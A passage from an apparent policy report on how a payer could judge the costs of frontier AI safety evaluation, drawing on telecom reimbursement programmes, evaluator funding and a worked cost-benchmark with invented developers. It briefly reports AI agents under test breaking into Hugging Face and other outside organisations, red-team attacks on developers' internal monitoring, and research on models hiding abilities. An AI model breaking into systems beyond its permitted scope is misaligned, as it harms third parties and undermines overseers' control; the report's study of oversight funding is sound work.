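| Cheapest of the others | 60 | 88 |

This developer reports a cost of 92. The choice between average and best practice changes its norm by only 1.3 with common accounts, but by more than 19 without them. Without common accounts, either norm also makes the developer look wasteful when it has only used a different price for computing. SFA couldn't correct this error because it needs many more firms.

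The payer would also have to limit the comparison to work that developers do in much the same way. Running a specified test on a finished model might qualify. Inventing a new test is more like grid planning, because the developer pays for it now and the benefits come later. The payer could cover such work separately, but developers would then gain by classifying other costs as part of it. A researcher who runs tests in the morning and designs them in the afternoon could record the whole day as design. European energy regulators make a similar division, and Agrell and Bogetoft report that it is not uncommon for only 60 to 70 per cent of a network's actual costs to be subject to incentives. The payer would need common rules for recording staff time, and auditors with enough access to check the records.

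Those auditors would see figures that developers want to keep from their rivals. A developer that challenged its norm would need to know what its comparators had spent and on what, but the payer might have promised those comparators secrecy. Germany's regulator could not use the international transmission study because of this conflict. Before collecting cost data, a payer would therefore have to decide how much of each developer's data the others may see.

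## American programmes that repaid telecom carriers for security work

A payer that must keep firms' accounts secret can still publish typical prices for individual purchases. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, did this in 2021, before it began repaying smaller carriers for removing equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had earlier paid to make telephone networks easier to wiretap, negotiating prices without a published list. Neither programme compared firms' total costs, but both spent public money on security work at private technology companies, so they resemble AI safety reimbursement more closely than hospital or electricity regulation does.

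### Paying for wiretaps

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 required carriers to make their networks able to support court-approved wiretaps, and Congress authorised $500 million to help them pay for the work. According to *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, the money was for the direct cost of modifying equipment installed by 1 January 1995. Carriers generally had to pay for newer equipment themselves, though the government could help pay if a carrier couldn't reasonably comply otherwise.

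A cut-off date keeps companies from buying unsuitable equipment in the hope that the government will pay to fix it. But this one also gave carriers a reason not to upgrade their old switches (the machines that route calls), because the law treated those switches as compliant until the FBI agreed to pay. Five landline carriers told the auditors that they had activated wiretap software on all 1,285 of their newer switches but on only 39 per cent of the 4,135 older ones. Those that still had old switches to convert said they were waiting for the FBI's money. A similar date for AI would cover little, since developers replace their models within months.

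The FBI bought most of the software directly from equipment manufacturers, expecting a better price than individual carriers would get. It paid about $400 million for licences under agreements negotiated between 1998 and 2003, and $50 million for additional software. Carriers received the software free and could also use it on newer equipment, which they were generally expected to pay for under the law.

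The auditors found that the FBI had paid much less than the manufacturers first proposed. This is weak evidence that the price was fair, because a seller that expects to bargain can start high. In its 2008 audit, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General repeated the finding with the qualification "at least when compared to" those first proposals. The auditors offered no opinion on whether the prices were reasonable because the FBI's cost information gave them no basis for one. Congress had asked for such a judgement from the beginning. GAO's *Status of CALEA Implementation* (1996), a review by Congress's own auditors, was supposed to assess whether the payments were reasonable, but the FBI had not yet made any.

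Carriers also wanted payment for activating the software. In September 2005 the FBI settled with one carrier at an average of $2,530 per switch for 1,158 switches, and with another at $2,410 for 667. Negotiations with a third carrier stalled, and a fourth asked for $170 million, which the FBI called completely unjustified. At $2,530 each, $170 million would cover about 67,000 switches, six times the number in the FBI's first round of deadline extensions for the whole industry. The fourth carrier may have wanted payment for other work as well. Two carriers' prices are enough to raise doubts about a claim that large, though far too few to show whether $2,410 or $2,530 is the efficient price.

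After ten years, the FBI estimated that carriers had activated the software on only 10 to 20 per cent of landline switches. The auditors couldn't confirm even that figure, because nobody had a complete list of carriers and carriers didn't have to report their progress. They blamed the delay mainly on a dispute over what the law required. The industry's 1997 technical standard left out nine capabilities that law enforcement wanted, and the argument over them lasted until 2002. By 2006 almost 90 per cent of wiretaps were on mobile networks, and the auditors advised the FBI to reconsider spending its last $45 million on landlines.

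### The FCC's catalogue of costs

The FCC's programme, often called Rip and Replace, followed a 2019 law on equipment that threatens national security. It repays carriers with up to ten million customers for removing, replacing and disposing of Huawei and ZTE equipment obtained by 30 June 2020. The new equipment must be comparable to the old. A carrier with an old mobile network may install 4G equipment that is ready for 5G, since the older kind may no longer be on sale. But a carrier that replaces a microwave link with optical fibre has to pay the extra cost itself.

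To estimate what all this would cost, the FCC hired a company called Widelity, which interviewed people in the industry in confidence. The FCC published a draft price list in March 2021, took public comments and adopted a final version in August. The FCC's *Final Catalog of Eligible Expenses and Estimated Costs* (2021), a corrected edition from September, covers equipment, software and services, and gives most items a low, a high and an average cost:

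| Item | Low | High | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security guard, per hour | $25 | $45 | $35 |
| Indoor fibre terminal for a customer | $100 | $425 | $262.50 |
| Switch for a small business or campus network | $2,195 | $239,270 | $120,732.50 |
| Switch for a medium business or campus network | $239,270 | $478,537 | $358,903.50 |

The average is the midpoint of the range, so a single extreme price can change it a lot. For one kind of optical equipment, the FCC lowered the bottom of the range from $83,000 in the draft to $3,454. If the top was $120,000 in both versions, the average fell from $101,500 to $61,727. An average of actual purchases would have fallen much less if only one buyer had paid the low price.

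A carrier could enter the catalogue's average in its application without further evidence. It needed a supplier's quote to use a different figure, to claim for an item with no range in the catalogue, or to show what a comparable replacement would cost if it planned an upgrade. The catalogue gave no range for network automation, some security equipment or the services of network integrators, who make different systems work together. The FCC considered these eligible but too variable to price in advance.

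A cost catalogue also has to state the right unit. The catalogue listed visits to install equipment at $2,500 to $12,500 "per end-user", but the FCC meant the cost of all the visits in a local service area. A carrier with 100 customers in an area could have read the average as $750,000 instead of $7,500. The FCC later removed "per end-user".

### From estimate to invoice

The catalogue helped set each carrier's budget but not its final payment. According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2025), a set of answers to carriers' questions, the FCC pays only for reasonable costs that a carrier has actually incurred, up to its allocation. If a carrier used the catalogue to price an item, it must replace that price with a real quote, contract or invoice before claiming for the item. FCC staff and an outside fund administrator then match each invoice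 to a line in the approved estimate and compare it with the catalogue's price range.

A carrier that spends less than its allocation is therefore reimbursed only for what it spends, so it gains nothing by bargaining with suppliers. The catalogue's price range limits how much it can overpay, but suppliers can also read the catalogue and see roughly what price the FCC will accept.

A carrier must provide more evidence for work by its own staff, because no supplier sends an invoice. It must report each employee's tasks, hours and pay, and supply timesheets or pay records. The FCC doesn't cover rent, general accounting or other overheads that the carrier would have had anyway. If a carrier buys from a company with the same owner, that company must bill at cost. Lawyers and consultants who handle the paperwork must bill by the hour rather than charge a fixed fee, which makes their work easier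 to check but gives them no reason to finish quickly.

The checks continue after payment. Carriers report progress every 90 days and spending twice a year, and keep their records for ten years. When a project closes, the FCC asks for bank statements or similar proof that the carrier paid selected invoices. Auditors can also visit sites.

This scrutiny also burdens carriers. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026) reports that carriers asked for more time partly because the FCC had withheld payments during audits. In *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*, Neenan (2026) reports that a consulting firm complained that four months is too short for the closing paperwork and asked the FCC to pay for consultants to help with it.

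### When the claims exceeded the budget

The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress provided $1.9 billion, including $1.895 billion for reimbursement. Carriers asked for more than $5.6 billion. According to the Benton Institute's *Chairwoman Rosenworcel's Update on the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2022), many of the first applications lacked an adequate cost estimate or supporting documents, so the FCC had to give applicants time to correct them.

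The law gave priority to carriers with up to two million customers. Converge Digest (2022), relaying the FCC's announcement, puts their reasonable and supported cost estimates at $4,640,284,672. This was far more than the budget, so the FCC gave each carrier the same share of its approved estimate, about 39.5 per cent. The carriers still had to remove all of their Huawei and ZTE equipment.

Cutting every allocation by the same percentage rewards a high estimate. If two carriers will each spend $10 million, but one has an approved estimate of $10 million and the other $15 million, the first receives $3.95 million and the second about $5.9 million. The FCC reviewed the estimates and refused to accept allowances for unexpected costs, but some cost ranges, such as those for switches, were so wide that a carrier could overestimate just by using the published average. Under its rules, the FCC also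 won't adjust an allocation later if a carrier's plans change. This doesn't show that carriers exaggerated, and many may have underestimated.

The shortage also changed carriers' incentives. A carrier given $3.95 million towards a $10 million project pays for every dollar above $3.95 million itself, so it has a strong reason to economise. It also has a reason to wait for more money, and many did. Broadband Breakfast describes repeated delays until Congress acted in late 2024. The new law let the FCC borrow $3.08 billion to fund the programme fully, which it did in March 2025, and carriers with their full costs covered no longer gained by saving.

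The FCC has since repaid the loan, with help from a June 2026 auction of wireless licences that raised $3.572 billion in winning bids (Krishnan 2026, *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*). Carriers had completed 53 of 126 projects by June, up from 13 in December (Broadband Breakfast 2026, *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress*). Most projects were due by 8 May. The FCC has granted dozens of extensions, most recently to 14 companies in October (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *FCC OKs 14 More 'Rip And Replace' Extensions*). Carriers most often blame equipment shortages for the delays.

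The FCC also checks that carriers have done the work. In October, Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* reported that a carrier had agreed to pay $11,000 because it couldn't confirm it had properly destroyed the equipment it removed.

### Fixed sums for those who want them

The FCC is going further with another catalogue, which covers the costs of moving satellite services out of the upper C-band, a part of the radio spectrum. Legal 500's *Wireless Roundup (November 2026)* (2026) describes a proposal under which the FCC would presume that costs within the listed ranges are reasonable. Operators of existing ground stations could also choose a lump sum instead of reimbursement for their actual costs.

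Letting operators choose a lump sum resembles the two-contract menu in regulatory theory, and would also mean fewer invoices for them to submit. The amount is hard to set. If the FCC offers $82,500, an operator that can move for $70,000 will take the lump sum and keep $12,500. The FCC saves money if the operator would otherwise have let its costs rise above $82,500, but overpays if the operator would have spent about $70,000 anyway.

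### Pricing items or judging results

A project's cost is the price of each item multiplied by the quantity, added up over all the items:

C = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ

A catalogue helps a payer judge prices, but it doesn't show whether the quantities are sensible. Suppose two carriers serve similar areas with towers that cost $100,000 each, but one uses 10 towers and the other 15. Every invoice would match the catalogue, even though the second carrier spent $500,000 more. A benchmark estimated from firms' results would show the difference, because it compares total cost with the number of customers or the area served. However, a payer using it might mistake the extra towers needed in a hilly area for waste.

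The FCC could also control quantities by requiring carriers to list the equipment they already owned, so that reviewers could ask why a carrier with 10 old towers needed 15 new ones. The FBI's programme had a similar basis for checking quantities because switches can be counted, although nobody had counted all of them.

A benchmark requires several comparable firms with measurable outputs and consistent accounts. A catalogue requires clearly defined items and reliable prices, and it can work for a single firm if its suppliers have plenty of other customers. That could be useful because there are only a handful of frontier developers. But the payer has to get the prices from someone, and the people Widelity interviewed worked in the industry that would receive the money. A catalogue also goes out of date, whereas the payer can update a benchmark every year with new results.

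Companies can exploit a catalogue by buying more than they need or by describing an item as something more expensive. In the FCC's list, the most expensive small switch costs the same as the cheapest medium one, but the average cost for medium switches is nearly three times that for small ones. Medicare's fixed rates by diagnosis create the same temptation. With a benchmark, a company gains less by buying extra equipment, because it looks inefficient unless the payer counts the equipment as output. It gains more by cutting quality or by agreeing with its rivals to keep costs high.

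### What a catalogue could price for AI safety

A price catalogue could cover some of what frontier developers spend on safety. A payer could find the usual price of computing, which many companies rent by the hour, and of secure servers, background checks and standard tests that several outside laboratories offer. For services that only two or three third-party evaluators provide, the catalogue would contain little more than their own asking prices. The FCC's rule on common ownership would also matter, because a developer might run its tests on its own chips or rent chips from an investor.

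Red-teaming is harder to price. A payer could list the hourly rate for a virologist who tries to get dangerous help from a model, but not the number of hours needed. At an illustrative $200 an hour, a 300-hour exercise costs $60,000 and a 600-hour one $120,000. The longer exercise may be more thorough or just slower. A 300-hour cap on reimbursement may force the virologist to stop just before finding something, but without a cap the developer has no reason to limit the hours.

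For research, the payer doesn't know what to list. A team trying to find out whether a model is concealing its abilities may abandon its first method after a month and need different equipment for the second. There is no old system to replace item by item, and suppliers can't quote a price for a test that hasn't been invented. The CALEA dispute suggests that even agreeing on what a finished result must do could take years. A payer could still use a catalogue to price the researchers' computing time and check their hours against timesheets, as the FCC does for carriers' own staff. But it would be paying the cost of whatever research the developer chose to do, and would need other experts to judge whether that research was worth funding.

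## Who pays for frontier AI evaluation in 2026

The FCC can compare a carrier's claim with a supplier's invoice, but one of the best-known AI investigations of 2026 had no invoice for labor or computing. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, investigated what the agents had done. METR took no payment, and OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use.

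### An inquiry on free credits

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. They had little time and a huge volume of agent records, so they relied on OpenAI's models to read many of them. Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that they used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

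The $400,000 is what an outside customer would have paid for the same use, as one reader notes in the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. Running the models presumably cost OpenAI less. Suppose it cost OpenAI $150,000, and METR's staff time cost $100,000. The inquiry then has three plausible costs:

| Way of counting | Cost |
|---|---|
| What METR spent | $100,000 |
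| What METR and OpenAI spent together | $250,000 |
| Staff time plus computing at customer prices | $500,000 |

A payer that reimbursed METR's recorded spending would pay $100,000. If it then compared other evaluators with METR, one that bought the same computing at customer prices would look five times as expensive.

Evaluators could partly solve this problem by recording gifts. The research nonprofit MATS does this in *Financial Transparency*, which lists access to OpenAI's products as a non-cash donation worth an estimated $120,000. But valuing free access at the customer price may overstate what an evaluator needed, because people use more of something when it is free.

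Evaluators that do not pay for their computing may also watch their usage less closely. In March 2026, hackers stole a key to METR's account with a model developer and used credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks, more than the Hugging Face inquiry consumed. METR (2026) says it missed the theft partly because its staff were used to heavy usage and strange error messages, and its dashboard did not show everyone the requests that had hit a usage limit. It also had no natural ceiling on spending, because it was not paying. METR has since added spending alerts where it can. A payer comparing evaluators' computing use would need to exclude stolen usage to avoid counting it as safety work.

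Free credits also give an evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. METR acknowledged in a disclosure reported by NPR that free computing and access to unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies." One LessWrong commenter argued that the Hugging Face report could not be called independent, since OpenAI could redact it and could refuse METR access next time. METR would reply that, except where its report says otherwise, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI also invited the team back twice after the two days first planned proved too short.

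With funding from another source, evaluators would no longer depend on free credits, but they would still need the developer's permission for access. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, said that as far as they knew, everyone who examined the incident did so at OpenAI's discretion. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and has the staff and money to use them.

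Developers' control of access also affects what an evaluation costs. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its work to fit. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 days. If five specialists cost $1,000 each per day, four days cost $20,000 and 20 days cost $100,000. A cost norm based on the shorter evaluation would make the recommended one look wasteful, even though the two would differ in scope.

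### METR's donors

METR can work without fees because donors fund it. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to mid-August 2026. CNBC (2026) compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, from METR's most recent tax filing. The increase is probably real, but a commitment can cover several years, so the two figures are not directly comparable. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a single donor initiative. That is more than METR's total contributions for 2024, so some of the money presumably appears in another year's accounts.

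METR's donors include foundations, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from their employees. These rules protect it from a developer that threatens to stop paying, but they leave it dependent on philanthropists, whose interests can change for reasons unrelated to how much testing new models need.

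Donations are also a poor guide to what the work should cost. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. It then raised nearly five times that total. METR may well have found more work worth doing, including incident investigations that nobody had planned in 2025. But nonprofits tend to spend what they raise, so a benchmark based on their budgets would partly measure their donors' generosity.

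Other organisations have different funders. Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks. Its *Funders* page lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. An earlier Coefficient Giving grant provided $600,000 specifically for computing, which gives the evaluator a set budget that does not come from the company it is testing. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry tasks, raised $40 million from investors in August and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. Commercial evaluators do charge prices, but the price of testing how well a model does legal work is a poor guide to the cost of testing whether it would help a terrorist.

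### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Anthropic's first evaluators come from Faculty, an AI specialist owned by the consulting firm Accenture. They will have access similar to an employee's, and will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent. It said independent evaluation had no settled funding system and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources."

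NPR reports that Accenture also helps Anthropic get businesses to use its AI tools. That work could be worth more to Accenture than the evaluation contract, so even a generous evaluation fee might not make it independent. The relationship also makes the fee a less reliable guide to what evaluation is worth, because Accenture might charge little to win other business, or a developer might pay extra to keep a valued partner. The FCC's rule on common ownership would not address this, because Accenture and Anthropic are separate companies.

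Anthropic is also talking to METR and other nonprofits that would use their own money to try parts of the arrangement. If they go ahead, Anthropic could have evaluators doing similar work inside the company under two kinds of funding. A payer might learn something from comparing the two groups if they had the same access.

OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. On 22 October, METR listed among its updates a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring by a METR employee and a Redwood employee. METR says in *Featured Research* that it takes no compensation for assessing risks from frontier models, so a larger role for it at OpenAI would not necessarily establish a price for this work.

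Critics doubt that people who work alongside a company's staff can stay impartial. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*) that auditors who go for drinks with the staff come to see them almost as friends. Amodei promised that Anthropic's evaluators could publish their findings and that the company would not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Anthropic would keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, which Chiodo thinks concedes too much.

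Yet Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Embedding gives auditors that access if the staff feel free to talk. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. An evaluator would bill the same amount whether the staff had spoken openly or said as little as possible.

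Thorough auditing may also be expensive. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. The cost of an audit would then depend partly on how the developer organises its work, and the payer would have to decide whether a larger audit team reflected a harder job or an overstaffed developer.

### What the laws do about payment

California has gone further than most American states in creating a market for evaluation. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to certify independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that can test frontier models, by 1 January 2028. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September along with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills.

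Other governments are trying versions of the same idea. Connecticut's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verification organisations under a pilot scheme, and a company they certify will be in a better position if someone sues it. Virginia has told a commission to study the model. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers.

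Under this family of schemes, developers would typically choose and pay their own verifier, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The two sides would then negotiate the price. If the state certifies very few verifiers and developers must use one, the verifiers can charge well above cost. Connecticut's limit of five could have this effect, although certification there provides an advantage in court and isn't required to do business. With many verifiers, competition should lower prices but may also lower quality. A state that capped fees to prevent high markups would need to know what verification costs.

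*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's SB 53, passed in 2025, as trusting developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks in the RAISE Act and SB 315. Under such laws, developers normally pay for their own risk management, and nobody has to decide whether they spent too much. The state's checks need separate funding. Charging developers for those checks would shift the regulator's costs onto the industry but would not set a price for the developers' own tests.

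The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use third-party evaluators but does not require it, NPR reports. Koivula and Tlaie note that the Act's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, requires an independent assessment in some situations. The Union also pays for some expertise. METR gets a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. In June the Union appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel. This money helps the regulator understand evaluations rather than paying for each developer's evaluations.

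President Trump called the White House accord of late September "morally binding", so its enforcement depends on the companies' own sense of obligation. Who pays the evaluators and how much access they get remain unsettled, and the administration has preferred to leave such matters to the industry. One official told Curi (2026) for *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that the top companies needed to agree on what they wanted.

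### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a fund that chooses and pays the assessors. A company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they made the proposal in July 2025, the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compare these payments with what large American companies pay for financial audits.

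The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could provide the initial money, but an independent nonprofit would run the fund. The nonprofit would decide who qualifies as an assessor and which methods are acceptable, and would replace an assessor that had worked with one company for too long. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference, and a developer could not punish a critical assessor by switching to another.

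The contribution would rise automatically as developers built more data centres, which the authors see as an advantage. But evaluation costs may not rise or fall with capital spending. Suppose one developer invests $100 billion and another $20 billion, and each has a model that needs $20 million of testing. The first pays $50 million and the second $10 million, so the fund has $60 million for $40 million of work. If the fund's managers spend the remaining $20 million just because they have it, the levy has led to unnecessary spending. If testing becomes more difficult while investment falls, the fund could run short. A developer that rents its computing could also pay very little, unless the formula counted rent.

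The levy determines only how much money the fund receives, but the fund would be well placed to learn what evaluations should cost. It would buy similar work for several developers, see all the bills, and could ask assessors to record their hours and computing use in the same way. When it replaced an assessor, it would get a second price for work on the same developer, though the new assessor's costs would include time spent learning the developer's systems. These records could eventually support a cost benchmark.

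Government funding would have the same advantages if one agency bought all the evaluations, but the agency would depend on annual budgets and on politicians who might dislike the results. Koivula and Tlaie's fund would instead need the cooperation of the companies it was meant to check, at least until a law made contributions compulsory. A company that disliked the fund's choice of assessor could threaten to leave.

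### Developers choosing their own auditors

Supporters of licensed private verifiers point out that governments understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to safety standards. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for a version that he likens to bank supervision. Supporters argue that verifiers close to the technology could update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a law, and that competition would reward better methods. A commentary in Fortune (2026) predicts that verification could become a profession, as financial auditing did, if the FRONTIER Act takes effect.

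The AI Frontiers essay objects that competition rewards verifiers for giving customers whatever they want. In the earlier example of a biological weapons test, careful work cost 90 and a set of written questions cost 40. If two licensed verifiers each offer one of these and their certificates count equally, a developer saves 50 by choosing the questions and is less likely to face an awkward finding. The careful verifier loses business and may lower its standards to survive. The essay proposes compulsory insurance instead, so that an insurer risks its own capital on the assessment.

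Fathom, a nonprofit, turned the idea of licensed verifiers into model legislation. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that evaluators who rely on the big AI companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff" if the government did not oversee them. He expects licensing to prevent this, since a verifier that loses its licence loses all of its customers. The threat of losing a licence only works if the licensing agency can recognise a shallow test. An agency with that ability could probably also commission the tests itself, or at least choose who carries them out.

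Experience with financial auditing supports the critics. Koivula and Tlaie cite research showing that auditors' financial incentives bias their findings towards what management wants, and note that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. Financial auditing survived that scandal, which suggests that developers could go on paying under stricter rules. Who chooses the auditor also matters more than who pays, because a developer that pays the whole bill can't shop for a lenient auditor if a regulator or a fund makes the choice.

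Evaluators who take no money from a developer can still have personal ties to it. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the top companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to testing their models. Both points seem fair. A rule that excluded everyone with such ties would leave few qualified evaluators, and those who remained could charge more.

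### What developers spend themselves

Developers do much of their own testing, so a payer would also need figures from inside the companies. Public figures are hard to interpret. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) reports that the incident is costing OpenAI millions of dollars, but cautions that the company may have moved computing from its research budget instead of buying more. An OpenAI engineer said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security." If OpenAI delays a profitable product to free up computing for an investigation, the delay may cost more than the computing, and OpenAI need not record either amount as safety spending.

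Anthropic has had similar costs. It temporarily halted external cyber evaluations after its models broke into outside organisations during tests. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that cyber evaluations are unusually likely to produce such behaviour, partly because evaluators run them many thousands of times and some use models with reduced safeguards. A developer must therefore pay to make the evaluations themselves safe. Payers might disagree about whether secure test environments count as an evaluation cost or as general security.

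The figures that are public mostly describe organisations, and a payer needs the cost of particular pieces of work:

| Public figure | Amount | What a payer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for METR's Hugging Face inquiry | About $400,000 | Staff costs, and what the computing cost OpenAI |
| Contributions to METR, 2024 | $13.6 million | Spending on each evaluation |
| Commitments to METR, six months of 2026 | About $71 million | When METR will spend it, and on what |
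| Epoch AI's general grant, October 2026 | $22.7 million | The share that pays for testing models |
| OpenAI's costs from the Hugging Face incident | Millions of dollars | How much was extra spending |

METR's tests of monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI are the closest to comparable jobs. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. The October test of OpenAI's monitoring took two people three weeks, or twice as much labor. Both tests found several new weaknesses. The Anthropic test covered only some of that company's systems, and OpenAI's may have been larger or harder to attack. A payer that counted each test as one unit of safety output would therefore conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the OpenAI work cost twice as much as it should have. To judge whether the extra labor was justified, the payer would need to know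 how much each test covered, how much computing it used and how serious the weaknesses were.

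## A best-practice benchmark for AI evaluation costs, worked through

A regulator with records of that kind from every frontier developer could estimate what each one's safety work should have cost. No regulator has tried this, so the example uses five invented developers with invented costs and outputs.

### Five developers and their cost norms

The regulator first decides which costs are eligible. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body, describes a process in which developers first assess a model's capabilities and then assess their mitigations, the measures meant to prevent those capabilities from causing harm. The regulator could pay for both assessments and for monitoring AI agents at work. It would exclude product development, and it would pay separately for research into new kinds of test.

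Next it defines two outputs. One evaluation suite is a fixed set of tests run on one finished model, and one monitoring unit is a million hours of agent activity in which software checked every action and a person investigated every alarm. All five developers then report their staff time, computing and outside fees for the same year under the same accounting rules.

With so few developers, the regulator uses the simplest norm available, which is the cost of the cheapest other developer that did at least as much of both kinds of work. This norm relies only on free disposal. The benchmark share is 0.5, and a developer with no comparator gets its cost back. In millions of dollars, the results are:

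| Developer | Evaluation suites | Monitoring units | Cost | Comparator | Cost norm | Payment | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 40 | B | 55 | 47.5 | 7.5 |
| B | 10 | 6 | 55 | C | 70 | 62.5 | 7.5 |
| C | 12 | 6 | 70 | D | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| D | 12 | 10 | 90 | none | none | 90 | 0 |
| E | 8 | 5 | 65 | B | 55 | 60 | −5 |
| Total | | | 320 | | | 340 | 20 |

E spent 65. B spent only 55, though it ran two more suites and one more monitoring unit than E, so E's norm is 55. E receives half of its norm plus half of its own cost, which comes to 60, so it loses 5.

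Each norm is what a real developer spent on at least as much work, so the regulator could defend it fairly easily in court. The norms are also lenient. C spent 15 more than B, did the same amount of monitoring and ran two more suites, so the regulator can compare C only with D, and C gains 10.

In its first year the scheme costs the regulator 20 more than plain reimbursement. The regulator recovers the difference only if developers respond by cutting their costs. Once A, B, C and E have each cut theirs by about 10 per cent, the total payment is back to 320, and any further cuts leave the regulator better off than if it had kept reimbursing the old costs.

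In the last step, auditors check the accounts and a sample of the suites. Output affects the payment only through the choice of comparator, so rejecting bad work isn't enough. If the auditors rejected one of B's ten suites, B's norm would still be 70 and B would lose nothing. A would receive 7.5 more, because B would no longer have done as much as A. The regulator would therefore have to tell each developer how many suites to run, and fine any developer whose suites fail the audit.

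### When a developer has no comparator

No other developer did as much monitoring as D, so D is paid on a cost-plus basis, and its waste also raises C's payment. If D's cost rises by 10, D receives 10 more and C receives 5 more.

Assuming constant returns to scale would give D a norm. B did 6 monitoring units for 55, so 10 units at the same rate would cost about 91.7, with more than enough suites to match D's. D spent 90, so it would make a small gain. But the other norms would change too. In a full DEA calculation, three tenths of A's work plus nine tenths of B's matches C's output at a cost of 61.5. Without anyone doing anything differently, C's gain of 10 would become a loss of about 4, and the total bill would fall from 340 to 318.

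The assumption of constant returns may well be wrong here. Monitoring software is expensive to build and probably much cheaper to run for additional hours, so a large developer should have lower costs per unit than a small one. Scaling B up would then overpay D, and scaling B down would underpay E. Until the regulator has several years of data on how costs vary with size, it would do better to pay D its cost and check D's purchases against a price catalogue. If the accounts separate testing from monitoring, the regulator could also compare D's testing with C's, since C ran 12 suites as well. The auditors would then have to check that D hasn't moved testing staff into the monitoring accounts.

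A developer can also avoid comparison with a cheaper developer by adding work that the cheaper one has not done. If E added two monitoring units at a cost of 10, only D would have done as much, and E's norm would rise from 55 to 90. E would spend 75 and receive 82.5, turning its loss of 5 into a gain of 7.5. The regulator can prevent this by assuming convexity, which lets it compare E with a weighted combination of other developers. Three quarters of B plus a quarter of D would cover E's new workload for 63.75, and E would lose about 5.6.

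Suppose B leaves the group, perhaps because it stops training frontier models. The cheapest developer that matches A or E is now C, so both norms rise from 55 to 70, and A and E each receive 7.5 more. E goes from a loss of 5 to a gain of 2.5 without improving.

The best remedy is to keep B's last accounts in the comparison for a year or two, adjusted for price changes, as long as the evaluation suites stay roughly the same. Even then, a regulator that loses two of five developers may have to abandon the norm.

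### Product work in the safety accounts

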